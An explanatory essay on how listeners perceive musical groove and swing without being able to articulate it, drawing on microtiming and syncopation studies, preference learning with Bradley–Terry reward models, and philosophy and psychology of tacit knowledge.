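# Learning from human judgments that raters can perceive but cannot articulate

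## What does it mean to perceive a quality without being able to describe it?

Groove is the quality of music that gives listeners a pleasurable urge to move, or the experience of that urge. Listeners recognise groove quickly but find it much harder to say what in the sound they are responding to. In *Sensorimotor Coupling In Music And The Psychology Of The Groove*, Janata, Tomic and Haberman (2012) had students rate songs for groove with a slider, and the students tended to settle on a position within four to eight seconds.

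Many other judgments are like this. A reader can find a short story gripping, or a mathematician can find a proof elegant, without having a test for either quality. Developers train AI models on such judgments through preference learning, in which people choose between items and the model learns from their choices instead of from a written definition of what is good. Because people don't have to explain their choices, the model may learn the quality they perceived or only something that usually comes with it. Groove is convenient to study because an experimenter can shift the notes of a recording by a few hundredths of a second, leave everything else unchanged, and ask listeners to judge it again.

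### What listeners say groove is

Janata and colleagues also asked 153 people, most of them young adults, to write down what "the groove" meant to them. Apart from "music" and "groove", the most common words were "move", "dance", "beat" and "rhythm", followed by words like "feel", "make" and "want". The researchers summarized the answers as a pleasant sense of wanting to move along with the music, and most later research has kept roughly that definition. A musician quoted in *The Lucerne Groove Library* (Bechtold, Jerjen and colleagues, 2026) said, "Groove is when music makes me move." Other languages have words for much the same thing. Kawase (2023), in *Is happier music groovier?*, lists *nori* in Japanese, *balanço* in Brazil and *lüpfig* in Swiss German.

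Researchers still disagree about whether the pleasure of groove and the urge to move are one sensation or two, as *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* (2025) explains. Ratings of the two typically correlate above 0.8. *Four sources of pleasure associated with the experience of groove* (2026) argues that the pleasure has several origins. Janata and colleagues placed groove in the music, whereas *Exploring differences between groove and catchiness* (2025) treats it as a process in the listener. All of these accounts describe an effect, but a drummer would learn little from them about what to play to produce it.

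Swing, the rhythmic feel of most jazz, is also hard to define. It is closely related to groove. Music can groove without swinging, but music that swings always grooves, according to *Microtiming Deviations and Swing Feel in Jazz* (Datseris, Ziereis and colleagues, 2019). The paper quotes a 1937 list of musicians' vocabulary, whose author defined swing as "an almost imperceptibly hurried accent of the second and fourth beats" but then conceded that "the word really defies definition". He explained that most musicians protested that swing depended on a personal emotional response to rhythm, which no notation could capture.

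One well-understood ingredient of swing is that jazz players divide the beat into a long note and a short one. A computer can apply the same long-short ratio to any tune, but *What is This Thing Called Swing?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, notes that jazz musicians who hear the result can tell that something is missing. A popular candidate for the missing part is microtiming, which means playing notes a few to some tens of milliseconds before or after their place on an even metrical grid. In the piano recordings that Datseris and colleagues made, these deviations had a standard deviation of about 18 milliseconds. Producers can remove them by quantising a recording, which moves every note exactly onto the grid. *The Tight-interlocked Rhythm Section* (Hofmann, Wesolowski and Goebl, 2017) reports that dance music producers have often done this since the 1980s.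 Experiments conflict on whether microtiming produces groove or swing.

### Telling apart, agreeing and giving a reason

Someone who "knows groove when they hear it" might be able to tell two recordings apart, agree with other people about which is better, or explain why. People can have one of these abilities without the others.

Listeners who can tell recordings apart may still disagree about them. Senn, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Groove in drum patterns as a function of both rhythmic properties*, reconstructed 248 drum patterns from pop, rock, funk, heavy metal, hip hop and other tracks, and 665 people rated them online. Most listeners can presumably hear that a metal pattern and a funk pattern differ, but the ratings depended much more on taste than on the rhythmic features the researchers measured. Whether a listener thought the pattern belonged to a style they liked accounted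 for about 12% of the variation in ratings, while syncopation (accents on weak beats) and the density of notes accounted for about 1% each. Kilchenmann and Senn (2015), in *Microtiming in Swing and Funk affects the body movement behavior*, also describe studies in which people detected timing discrepancies but did not seem to enjoy them.

Raters can agree about a quality without sharing a definition of it. Janata and colleagues told 19 students to use their own definition of groove while rating 148 excerpts. The ratings were still consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 (a measure of how reliably a panel of raters orders a set of items, where 1 is perfect). With 19 raters, that alpha implies that two students' ratings correlated at only about 0.18 on average, so the panel's consistency comes from pooling many noisy opinions that lean the same way. This shared tendency seems stable, since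 a new set of listeners in *Elements of musical and dance sophistication predict musical groove perception* (2022) sorted songs into high and low groove much as Janata's students had.

Even professionals can perceive a quality without being able to describe it. In a 2022 experiment, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization had professional and semi-professional jazz musicians compare three versions of the same piano recordings. Lacking a better measure, the researchers counted a performance as swinging if expert listeners judged that it swung. The musicians gave the highest ratings to the version in which the pianist's downbeats came about 30 milliseconds late. According to the institute's press release, *The secret of swing*, the professionals reported afterwards that the soloist seemed to rub against the rhythm section in an enjoyable way, and they were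 surprised that they couldn't tell what caused this.

People can also give reasons for their judgments that listening tests don't support. Many musicians say that music without microtiming sounds unnatural and machine-like. Datseris and colleagues asked 160 listeners, nearly all of them musicians, to rate how natural jazz piano recordings sounded, and the quantised versions did as well as the originals (an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no difference). The researchers did not check whether these listeners believed that music needs microtiming to sound natural, so the result counts against a reason many musicians give but does not show that any individual listener was mistaken about their own judgments.

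In the same survey, listeners gave versions with doubled timing deviations clearly lower naturalness ratings than the originals, although no listener heard more than one version of any piece. A group's ratings can therefore distinguish two recordings that no member of the group has compared.

A rater who cannot explain a choice may therefore still be perceiving something, and a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater perceives what they describe. Theories of tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people show in their actions and judgments but cannot fully state, address why the ability to perceive a quality can be separate from the ability to describe it. For anyone training a machine on human judgment, raters' choices and the reasons they give are different data.

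### How a machine learns from choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from the problem that many goals are hard to write down as a formula. It is unclear, for instance, how to compute from a robot's sensor readings how well it has scrambled an egg. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Their raters watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Raters could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of answers was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

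Songs can illustrate the procedure as well as robots can. In Janata's study, the excerpt with the highest average groove rating was Stevie Wonder's "Superstition" (108.7 on a scale from 0 to 127), and the lowest was Adrian Legg's "Hymn for Jaco", a very slow solo guitar piece (29.3). Suppose a rater hears both and prefers "Superstition". That choice goes into a data set with thousands of others.

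The developers then fit a reward model to the data: a model that takes any single item and returns a number, its score. For text, the usual recipe is to take a pretrained language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Since the raters gave choices and not scores, the developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two items, then

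$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A score difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88% and a difference of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates who will win.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose "Superstition" and the model scores it one point above "Hymn for Jaco", the penalty is 0.31. If the model scores it one point below, the penalty is 1.31, and the procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score of "Superstition" relative to that of "Hymn for Jaco". The procedure repeats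 this over the whole data set.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 5 means nothing by itself. As Lambert points out, the winning item only has to beat the alternative that the rater saw, so it need not be good, and both answers to a question may be wrong. The basic model also puts every item on a single scale for all raters, which fits poorly with what Senn and colleagues found about taste. When two scores are far apart, the model predicts that the rater will almost certainly choose the higher-scoring item, but people occasionally make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

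A reward model can score outputs that no human has judged. Developers can use it to pick the best of several candidates, or to train a system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward model scores the system's outputs, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Christiano's version, people kept comparing new clips while the system was learning, partly to keep it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned scores.

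### Choices without reasons

The main alternative to choosing between two outputs is to grade each by a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model applies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own criteria and weights, and combines the weighted verdicts into the training reward. A rubric for groove might award two points if some accents fall off the beat and one point if the bass and the kick drum land together. If a track scores badly, anyone can see which items it failed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a pairwise comparison combines every consideration into one verdict, so choosing between two tracks does not show what was right or wrong with either.

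To write a rubric, somebody has to know the criteria and put them into words, which people find hard to do for groove. Even so, according to Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, developers now improve AI models mainly through rubrics, automatic checks and constitutions (written statements of principle), and have paid little attention to the parts of people's preferences that are hard to put into words. A reward model fitted to raw choices could in principle capture those parts, because nobody has to describe them first.

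A model trained on choices without reasons could learn to predict them from something other than the quality being judged. "Superstition" has more groove than "Hymn for Jaco", but it is also faster, and it is soul rather than folk. A model could use either of these differences to rank the pair correctly. The same patterns held across Janata's excerpts, where fast songs got higher groove ratings than slow ones, and soul and R&B got higher ratings than folk, jazz or rock. A song's average groove rating also correlated at 0.82 with how much the students enjoyed it and at 0.57 with how familiar it was.

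Any of these features could serve as a proxy: a feature that goes along with the quality in the training data but is not the quality. Models of written text run the same risk. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the things that sway raters and can end up in the finished model. (He also calls the reward model as a whole a proxy, since it stands in for what people want, but that is a wider use of the word.)

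The fitting procedure cannot distinguish groove from its proxies when they predict the same choices, because the penalty depends only on the two scores and the rater's choice. One model might score songs by how much they groove and another by how closely they resemble fast soul, and both could predict most of the choices in a collection like Janata's. Their scores would differ for a slow folk song that grooves or a fast soul track that does not.

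## What do listeners respond to when they hear groove?

Many musicians would say that listeners respond to small irregularities in timing, and the ethnomusicologist Charles Keil turned this idea into a theory. In 1987 he argued that swing comes from "little discrepancies within a jazz drummer's beat" and from similar mismatches between bass and drums, or between the soloists and the rhythm section. He called them participatory discrepancies because he thought they invite listeners to take part. As Kilchenmann and Senn recount, Keil at first included mismatches of pitch, timbre and loudness, but his later definition covered only timing, as does most of the research that tests his theory. He thought players had to work out the groove between themselves each time they played, and that it was not part of the composition.

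Kilchenmann and Senn also quote interviews in which professional jazz musicians treat timing as central but describe it mostly in metaphors. One called the ride cymbal pattern "solid" and the other drum sounds more "liquid". The pianist Fred Hersch said some playing is metronomic and "correct, but doesn't make you want to dance".

The theory is appealing because two performances of the same tune can differ in groove even when the notes are the same, and timing could explain the difference. It predicts that a recording will groove more as the musicians played it than after an editor has quantised it. The rival view, which researchers call the exactitude hypothesis, is that timing discrepancies reduce groove by blurring the regular beat people need to move to. It predicts that the quantised version will groove most.

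Whether listeners can hear such discrepancies depends on the task. Senn, Bullerjahn and colleagues (2017), in *Rhythmic Density Affects Listeners' Emotional Response to Microtiming*, cite laboratory work in which people noticed shifts of about 6 milliseconds in a rapid, even series of sounds, and shifts of about 2.5% of the interval in slower ones. Discrepancies are harder to hear in music. In a 2010 experiment, Matthew Butterfield moved the bass in jazz recordings up to 30 milliseconds ahead of or behind the drums, and listeners did barely better than chance at identifying which instrument was leading. Butterfield concluded that discrepancies this small were unlikely to matter for groove, but his test does not show this, since a shift might affect listeners who cannot say which instrument came first.

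### Taking the discrepancies out

Madison, Gouyon and colleagues, in *Modeling the Tendency for Music to Induce Movement in Humans* (2011), looked for the effect in existing recordings. They played 100 excerpts of Greek, Indian, jazz, samba and West African music, each 9 to 15 seconds long, to 19 Swedes with no musical training beyond school recorder lessons. The listeners rated how well each excerpt fitted the description "evokes the sensation of wanting to move some part of the body". The researchers then computed five rhythmic measures from the sound. Two of these measured microtiming, one for consistent shifts between beats and one for irregular shifts around them.

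Two of the other measures predicted groove: beat salience, which is how strongly the rhythm repeats at a comfortable pace for moving, and event density, which is roughly how much happens within each beat. Together, the five measures explained about 54% of the variation in groove across the 100 excerpts, but neither microtiming measure made a significant contribution of its own. In the Greek music, consistent microtiming was associated with less groove.

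This is weak evidence against Keil on its own. The excerpts differed in many ways besides timing, and the software cut the sound into slices of about 10 milliseconds, which is coarse for measuring discrepancies not much larger than that. The measures also explained only 14% of the variation in jazz, the music Keil wrote about most famously. But Senn and colleagues (2018) later located most of the drum strokes in their 248 patterns to within about 3 milliseconds, and they also found no detectable effect of microtiming on the groove ratings.

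Musicians don't seem to rely on microtiming when asked to play with groove, either. In a 2014 experiment that Kilchenmann and Senn describe, Madison and Sioros had musicians play unfamiliar melodies with as much groove as possible and with as little as possible. The musicians changed features such as syncopation but did not significantly change their microtiming.

A stronger test changes only the timing of a recording. This creates a minimal pair, two items that differ only in the quality under test. In 2013, Frühauf, Kopiez and Platz took a standard rock drum pattern with every stroke on the grid and moved either the bass drum or the snare 15 or 25 milliseconds early or late. Listeners rated the unshifted pattern highest. Ratings fell as the shifts grew, and fell more for the snare than for the bass drum and more for early strokes than for late ones.

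Arbitrary timing shifts might be an unfair test of groove, since musicians in each style have their own timing habits. In *The Effect of Microtiming Deviations on the Perception of Groove*, Davies, Gouyon and colleagues (2013) synthesised short jazz, funk and samba rhythms with the timing patterns typical of each style, and varied the size of the deviations from zero to about double the natural level. Microtiming lowered ratings of groove, liking and naturalness, except in a simple jazz shuffle. Ratings fell more among expert listeners than among untrained ones, which is a problem for a theory that relies on what experts hear.

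### The high groove zone

A defender of Keil could still object that a computer had made these discrepancies, whereas his theory is about what musicians do when they play together. Senn, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2016) met this objection by starting from real performances in *The Effect of Expert Performance Microtiming on Listeners' Experience of Groove*. They recorded one funk and one swing performance by a professional bassist and drummer who had played together for years. The musicians picked the passages they thought grooved best, and the researchers took 20 seconds of each.

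They then multiplied every deviation from the grid by the same factor, from 0% (fully quantised) to 200% (twice as loose as the performance) in steps of 20%. A note that the drummer had played 15 milliseconds early was exactly on the grid at 0%, 6 milliseconds early at 40% and 30 milliseconds early at 200%. The listeners were 79 music students, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 81 students of other subjects. Each heard either the funk or the swing versions and, after each one, filled in a questionnaire on the urge to move ("I felt like tapping my foot with the music"), enjoyment and irritation.

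Keil's theory predicts that ratings peak at the original performance, and the exactitude hypothesis predicts that they peak at the quantised version. The researchers instead found a plateau, which they call the "high groove zone". Ratings were high and did not differ significantly between versions, from the fully quantised one to one 20% looser than the performance. They fell only when the timing was looser still. A band that keeps its natural timing and a producer who quantises everything can therefore both end up with music that grooves. The original performance was near the loose end of the zone, so these musicians were playing about as loosely as they could without losing groove.

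When the researchers fitted curves to the ratings, the best point was a reduction of about 60%. That number deserves little weight, because the type of curve they used always has a peak or a trough, even when the data are nearly flat.

How much looseness listeners accept depends on the music. The typical deviation was about 16 milliseconds in the funk performance and 27 in the swing performance, so doubling the deviations moved the swing notes much further. Even so, ratings fell at about the same percentage of the original deviations in both styles. In their 2017 reanalysis, Senn and colleagues found that responses to the two styles were similar when deviations were measured relative to the average gap between notes. The funk clip had 214 notes and the swing clip 157, and the same shift disturbs a crowded rhythm more than a sparse one.

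The pattern of the timing discrepancies matters as well as their size. In a second experiment with 160 listeners, the same team found that shifting the whole bass part against the drums had no effect on the ratings, but shifting the snare against the rest of the drum kit lowered them. A fixed shift of the snare also irritated experts more than the varied deviations in the real performance. A few displaced strokes may stand out when the rest is perfectly regular, so the experiment by Frühauf and colleagues probably overstates how much ordinary microtiming lowers ratings.

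### Ratings and movement disagree

The 2016 questionnaire was half of a larger experiment. While the same 160 people listened, two cameras tracked a yellow table tennis ball on top of each person's headphones, and Kilchenmann and Senn calculated how strongly the person's head moved in time with the music. The listeners knew the cameras were filming them but not that anyone would measure their movement.

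The timing changes had no significant effect on how much the non-experts moved. The experts moved less to the quantised versions than to the versions with 60% smaller timing deviations or to the loosest versions, by about 0.4 standard deviations in each case. Yet in the questionnaire, they gave the quantised versions high ratings for the urge to move and the loosest versions low ones. Across all listeners, the rated urge to move and the measured movement correlated at only 0.15.

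Kilchenmann and Senn suggest that people may move to very loose music to find the beat rather than because it grooves. That would explain the movement to the loosest versions. Neither they nor their colleagues could explain why trained musicians would report an urge to move to quantised music and then keep fairly still.

The movement data give Keil only a little support. The original performance did not make experts move significantly more than the quantised version, although under his theory it should have. The effect also depends on a single step in the series, because movement was almost as low when the deviations were reduced by 80% as when they were removed. The ratings that Hofmann, Wesolowski and Goebl collected for a jazz trio in 2017 offer a similar hint, since listeners preferred small deviations to none. If there is a best amount of microtiming, it seems to be less than musicians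 play.

The disagreement also complicates measurement. Groove is an urge to move, and the two obvious ways to measure it, asking people and watching them, produced different results for the same music. A data set of ratings would include only the results from asking.

### Random deviations and regular delays

The experiments described so far treated all of a performer's deviations alike. Some might be habits that contribute to the music, while others come from the limits of motor control. Two experiments on jazz piano help separate these.

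In the first, Datseris and colleagues recorded a professional pianist playing twelve jazz pieces over quantised bass and drums. They then made a quantised version of each piece, one with the timing deviations doubled, and one with them inverted, so that early notes became equally late and late notes equally early. If the pianist's pattern of early and late notes created swing, inverting it should have ruined the effect.

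The listeners preferred the quantised versions. The odds of a higher swing rating were 1.65 times as great for a quantised version as for the original, but the confidence interval (1.03 to 2.65) nearly includes no effect, so it is safer to conclude that quantising did no harm than that it helped. Doubling the timing deviations cut the odds to 0.23 times those for the original. Inverting them had no significant effect overall (odds ratio 0.75) and clearly lowered the ratings of only two pieces. Professional jazz musicians gave lower ratings than the other listeners but ranked the versions in the same order.

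The deviations looked more like errors than deliberate choices. They followed a bell curve, and their spread stayed about the same whether the piece was slow or fast. But quantising left the pianist's average lead or lag in place and removed only the fluctuations around it. That average was never more than about 10 milliseconds early or late, so the experiment provided little evidence about players who habitually lag behind the beat.

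*Downbeat delays are a key component of the swing feel in jazz* (Nelias, Sturm and colleagues, 2022) tested such a habit. Jazz musicians in the experiment preferred late downbeats but could not say what they were hearing. Here the downbeat is the long note of each swung beat, and the offbeat is the short one. The researchers first quantised piano recordings to a fixed long-short ratio. In one version they then delayed the soloist's downbeats but kept the offbeats in time with the rhythm section. In another they delayed all the soloist's notes by the same amount.

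| Version | Swing ratings of 3 or 4 (out of 4) | Groove ratings of 3 or 4 (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 26% | 17% |
| Soloist's downbeats delayed | 60% | 41% |
| All the soloist's notes delayed | 35% | 35% |

Compared with the quantised version, delaying the soloist's downbeats multiplied the odds of a higher swing rating by 7.48 (confidence interval 3.19 to 17.54) and the odds of a higher groove rating by 3.42. Delaying every note had no significant effect on either rating, so lateness alone does not explain the higher ratings. The main analysis included only 37 musicians, but the swing result hardly changed when the researchers left out each of them in turn.

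There are reasons to be cautious about what caused the preference. The main result comes from three pieces. A fourth, "Serenade to a Cuckoo", showed little difference between the versions, and several participants commented that it sounded wrong. The researchers blamed an exaggerated long-short ratio, made a new version with a milder one, and found the expected preference among 30 musicians. Their explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the responses.

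To keep the offbeats together when they changed the soloist's downbeats, the researchers also had to make the rhythm section's long-short rhythm more uneven. In the repaired "Serenade", the soloist's long notes were 1.6 times as long as the short ones, while the rhythm section's ratio rose to 2.36. Some of the preference could be for a rhythm section that swings harder, so the versions are imperfect minimal pairs. Still, the change in the ratings was too large to dismiss.

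Most of the professional and semi-professional musicians heard a difference between all the versions of every piece. They reportedly could not identify its cause, but this evidence is weaker than the ratings because it is an informal report of what they told the researchers. The researchers also measured 456 recorded jazz solos and found that almost all the players delayed their downbeats, by about 30 milliseconds on average. The delays shrank at very fast tempos and were small in solos that didn't swing. Theo Geisel, one of the researchers, suggests in Science News' *Here's where jazz gets its swing* that professionals have learned to do this unconsciously, which would fit with the musicians' reports that they could not identify the cause.

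### Syncopation and density

Microtiming accounts for little of the difference between music that grooves and music that doesn't. Researchers have had more success explaining the difference by the rhythm itself, especially syncopation. In *Syncopation creates the sensation of groove in synthesized music examples* (2014), Sioros, Miron and colleagues had a computer add syncopation to simple piano melodies according to formal rules. Listeners reported more groove with a moderate amount than with none or a lot. Maria Witek and colleagues found the same inverted U that year with 50 drum patterns. The usual explanation is that a rhythm without surprises is boring, while one with too many makes the beat hard to find.

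Recent studies disagree on how general this curve is. *Embodied groove–synchrony model* (2026) calls the support for it robust. *Groove strength is associated with cortical β suppression and tapping stability* (2026) also reports it, in 28 participants, although the moderately syncopated pattern's lead over the simple one was much smaller than its lead over the complicated one. But *Null effect of perceived drum pattern complexity on the experience of groove* (Senn, Hoesl and colleagues, 2024) found no curve.

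One study measured the complexity of 40 drum patterns from well-known songs using listeners' judgments rather than counts of syncopations. In an earlier experiment, 220 people had heard the patterns in pairs and chosen the more complex one. The researchers had used these 4,400 choices to calculate a complexity score for each pattern with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models. When a new group of 179 listeners rated their urge to move, complexity had no significant effect (p = 0.834). The drum part of "Roxanne" got the highest rating, 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, and that of the funk classic "Cissy Strut" got the lowest, 2.5, though neither is at an extreme of complexity.

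Listeners may have responded to complexity despite the null result. The researchers suggest that simple patterns make people want to move because the beat is clear, and complex ones because they are interesting, so the two effects cancel out. The choice of patterns probably matters too. A computer can generate rhythms that are too dull or too confusing to dance to, but famous drummers rarely record them, so an experiment limited to real songs may cover only the top of the curve relating groove to complexity.

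Event density has a similar history. It was one of the best predictors in Madison's experiment, but in the 2018 drum experiment, density and syncopation each explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Much of this gap arises because Madison and colleagues predicted the average rating of each excerpt, which smooths out differences between listeners, while Senn and colleagues analysed 8,329 individual ratings, which include those differences. Senn's listeners also heard only drums, from a single set of recorded drum sounds, whereas Madison's heard whole recordings from five musical traditions. Rhythm can predict quite well which tracks a group will find groovy even if it poorly predicts how one person will rate one drum pattern.

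### Taste and familiarity

Much of the remaining variation comes from the listener. In the 2018 experiment, whether people thought a pattern belonged to a style they liked mattered far more than any rhythmic feature, and familiarity with the pattern explained about another 5% of the variation. Together, the two accounted for 15%. The causal direction is uncertain because listeners heard only drum patterns and had to guess the style, and someone who enjoys a pattern may be more willing to assign it to a style they like.

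Evidence is mixed on whether listeners hear more groove in familiar music. Madison and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between familiarity and groove. Janata and colleagues found a similar tendency in one experiment but no effect in another, and Witek's group found no effect.

Liking is harder to separate from groove, because the two ratings correlated at 0.78 in Madison's data. Still, the results suggest that listeners were not just reporting which music they enjoyed. The genres differed significantly in groove but not in how much people liked them. The links between groove and the rhythmic measures mostly held when the researchers controlled for liking, with the exception of jazz. Listeners also agreed more about groove than about which music was good, even though most of the music was unfamiliar to them.

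### Who hears what

People without musical training can therefore judge groove with some consistency when they compare whole pieces of music, but they are much less sensitive to timing than experts are. In the 2016 experiment by Senn and colleagues, experts became more irritated when the deviations were 40% larger than in the performance, and non-experts only when they were 80% larger. Timing explained about 20% of the variation in the experts' irritation and 8% in the non-experts'. In the downbeat experiment, fewer than half of the amateur jazz musicians and musicians from other genres heard differences between all the versions, so Nelias and colleagues left both groups out of the analysis. Their result concerns what experienced jazz players perceive, and it may not apply to most of their listeners.

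Experts' timing preferences differ between studies, however. In *Living Off-Grid* (Alton, Hershon and Nandhra, 2025), musicians preferred hip-hop slightly off the grid, while non-musicians preferred it fully quantised. In Datseris's experiment, professional jazz musicians, like the other listeners, preferred quantised piano. The experts in the 2016 experiment rated quantised and original timing about equally. Training seems to make people notice timing more, but their preferences vary with the music and the kind of deviation.

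Keil's theory came from the testimony of expert musicians, and Senn and colleagues suspect that it mainly reflects how experts hear. Even for experts, the strong form of the theory is wrong, because quantised music can groove and enlarging natural deviations reliably makes music groove less. The exactitude hypothesis is not much more accurate as a general rule, since competent human timing usually reduces groove only slightly or not at all.

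The downbeat result supports a narrower version of Keil's idea. A delay between the soloist and the rhythm section is one of the discrepancies he named, and it had a large effect. But this delay was regular and an editor could add it to a finished recording, so it did not have to come from players adjusting to one another. Nobody has ruled out that such adjustment adds something. Participants in Datseris's survey often said that it matters, and his pianist played along with a fixed backing track, so the adjustment could not be mutual. *Coupled-oscillator-humanizer revealed possible ensemble players' ability to discriminate cross-correlation structures* (2025) found only borderline significant evidence that ensemble players can hear how the timing of two drummers is related.

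The musicians were right that timing can matter and that they could feel it, but they wrongly credited looseness in general. The best evidence points to one specific habit, which most of them did not know they had.

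## Why can people judge well and explain badly?

The jazz soloists who play their downbeats slightly late seem not to know that they do it. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how people can have a skill without knowing such facts about it. Psychologists later studied a related question, with less flattering results, by comparing the reasons people gave for their choices with influences the experimenters had arranged.

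### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), rejected the theory that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then applying it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player has to think of the relevant maxim at the right moment and see how it fits the position. According to the theory, considering one rule well would require first considering another, and so on, so nobody could ever start.

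Ryle imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every maxim he can think of. The weak player might memorise them all and still play badly. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it, and that people acquire know-how through practice, criticism and example. He applied this to appreciation too, since nobody works out by argument that a joke is funny.

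Explaining is then a separate skill, and a good performer may lack it. Ryle wrote that experts in fields like mathematics and literary style "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it. But he held that skilled performances follow principles, and that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to state why someone tends to succeed. Aristotle, for example, wrote down rules of inference that people were already following. On this view, someone could write a correct manual of groove, but reading it would not teach anyone to play with groove.

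Some philosophers deny that there are two kinds of knowledge here. Snowdon questioned the distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later lecture with the same main title. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is grasping, in a practical way, the fact that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. Even if they are right, a person could grasp a fact practically and have no words for it, so the dispute makes little difference to what a rater can report.

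### Relying on what you don't notice

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi started from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" and tried to explain which things these are. When people recognise a friend, they attend to the face as a whole and rely on its features without attending to them. Polanyi called the first kind of awareness focal and the second subsidiary. He thought people can describe what they attend to, but often know little about what they only rely on.

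One of his examples was a file of 550 facial features that the British police used. Witnesses could assemble a suspect's likeness from it, but the result was still only one clue among others. Another was the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated when investigators showed him pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

Groove fits this description well. A listener attends to the groove and relies on accents, timing and much else to hear it. The jazz musicians who preferred late downbeats without knowing why apparently relied on the delay in this way.

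Polanyi also thought the two kinds of awareness compete. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he observed that a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself, and that a word repeated many times loses its meaning. A rater who listened for late downbeats might likewise stop hearing the swing for a while. But Polanyi thought analysing the parts could deepen understanding if the person then put them back together.

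Whether he thought such knowledge could be put into words is harder to say. He accepted that researchers can identify the movements that make up a skill. He even gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: a rider who tips by an angle $\alpha$ at speed $v$ should steer into a curve on that side with a radius $r$ that follows

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

This doesn't help someone learning to ride. Polanyi argued that every instruction leaves a gap the learner has to close, so knowledge can never be wholly explicit. His argument shows that words are useful only to someone who can apply them, but not that groove, or any other particular quality, depends on clues that nobody could list.

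### Three obstacles to putting it into words

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), classified tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. People can put relational tacit knowledge into words, at least a little at a time, but it may go unstated because someone is keeping a secret or because an expert doesn't realise which detail a learner is missing. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do but people cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thought that science could in principle explain this kind too.

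Collective tacit knowledge, like the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins said nobody could put it into words "as far as we can foresee", though he allowed that a genius might explain it tomorrow. He also stressed that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but he thought it could not judge whether the bread is good enough, because that standard is collective.

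Groove probably involves all three. A producer who always moves the snare slightly late, but has never mentioned it because nobody asked, has relational knowledge. A drummer's control over delays of a few hundredths of a second is somatic, and the downbeat experiment partly explained a similar ability. Knowing how loose a funk track can be before it sounds sloppy seems to be collective, since the answer differs between musical communities and changes over time. Taste strongly affects groove ratings, which may mean that the collective part is large, but taste can also be personal.

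*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins describes tasks rather than what people know. Collins suggested that bicycle riding is "not quite so tacit after all" because a robot might ride by using Polanyi's formula. But a cyclist's knowledge is the same whether or not the robot exists. The objection seems right, and it applies to swing. Researchers who measured the late downbeats put one cause of swing into words, but the musicians still knew it only by ear.

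The same critic discusses a case from Collins's research on early lasers. Some scientists built working lasers by copying designs with a short electrical lead, without knowing that its length mattered. The critic doubts that this counts as knowledge of the lead, because the scientists weren't responding to its length. A similar doubt would apply to someone who picks the better of two recordings by a proxy for groove.

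### Learning a rule without being able to state it

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber tested whether people could learn rules without being told them. Participants memorised strings of letters that looked arbitrary but obeyed an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letters could follow others. Reber then told them that the strings obeyed rules, but not what the rules were, and asked them to judge whether new strings obeyed them too. They were right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but could not state the grammar.

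Many researchers have replicated the basic result, though accuracy is more often between 60% and 70%. They disagree about what it means. In 1984 Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked people to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable, and the marked parts were enough to explain how accurately people sorted the strings. In 1990 Perruchet and Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters did nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings.

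Reber's participants may therefore have learned which fragments were common and used them as a proxy for the grammar. They could report some of these fragments, but the experimenter had asked for the grammar, which they had never learned. When a rater cannot state the rule a researcher has in mind, they may be using a cruder rule that they could state.

### Reasons that don't match causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked whether people know what influenced their judgments. In one study, they had 52 passersby judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, virtually all of them denied it.

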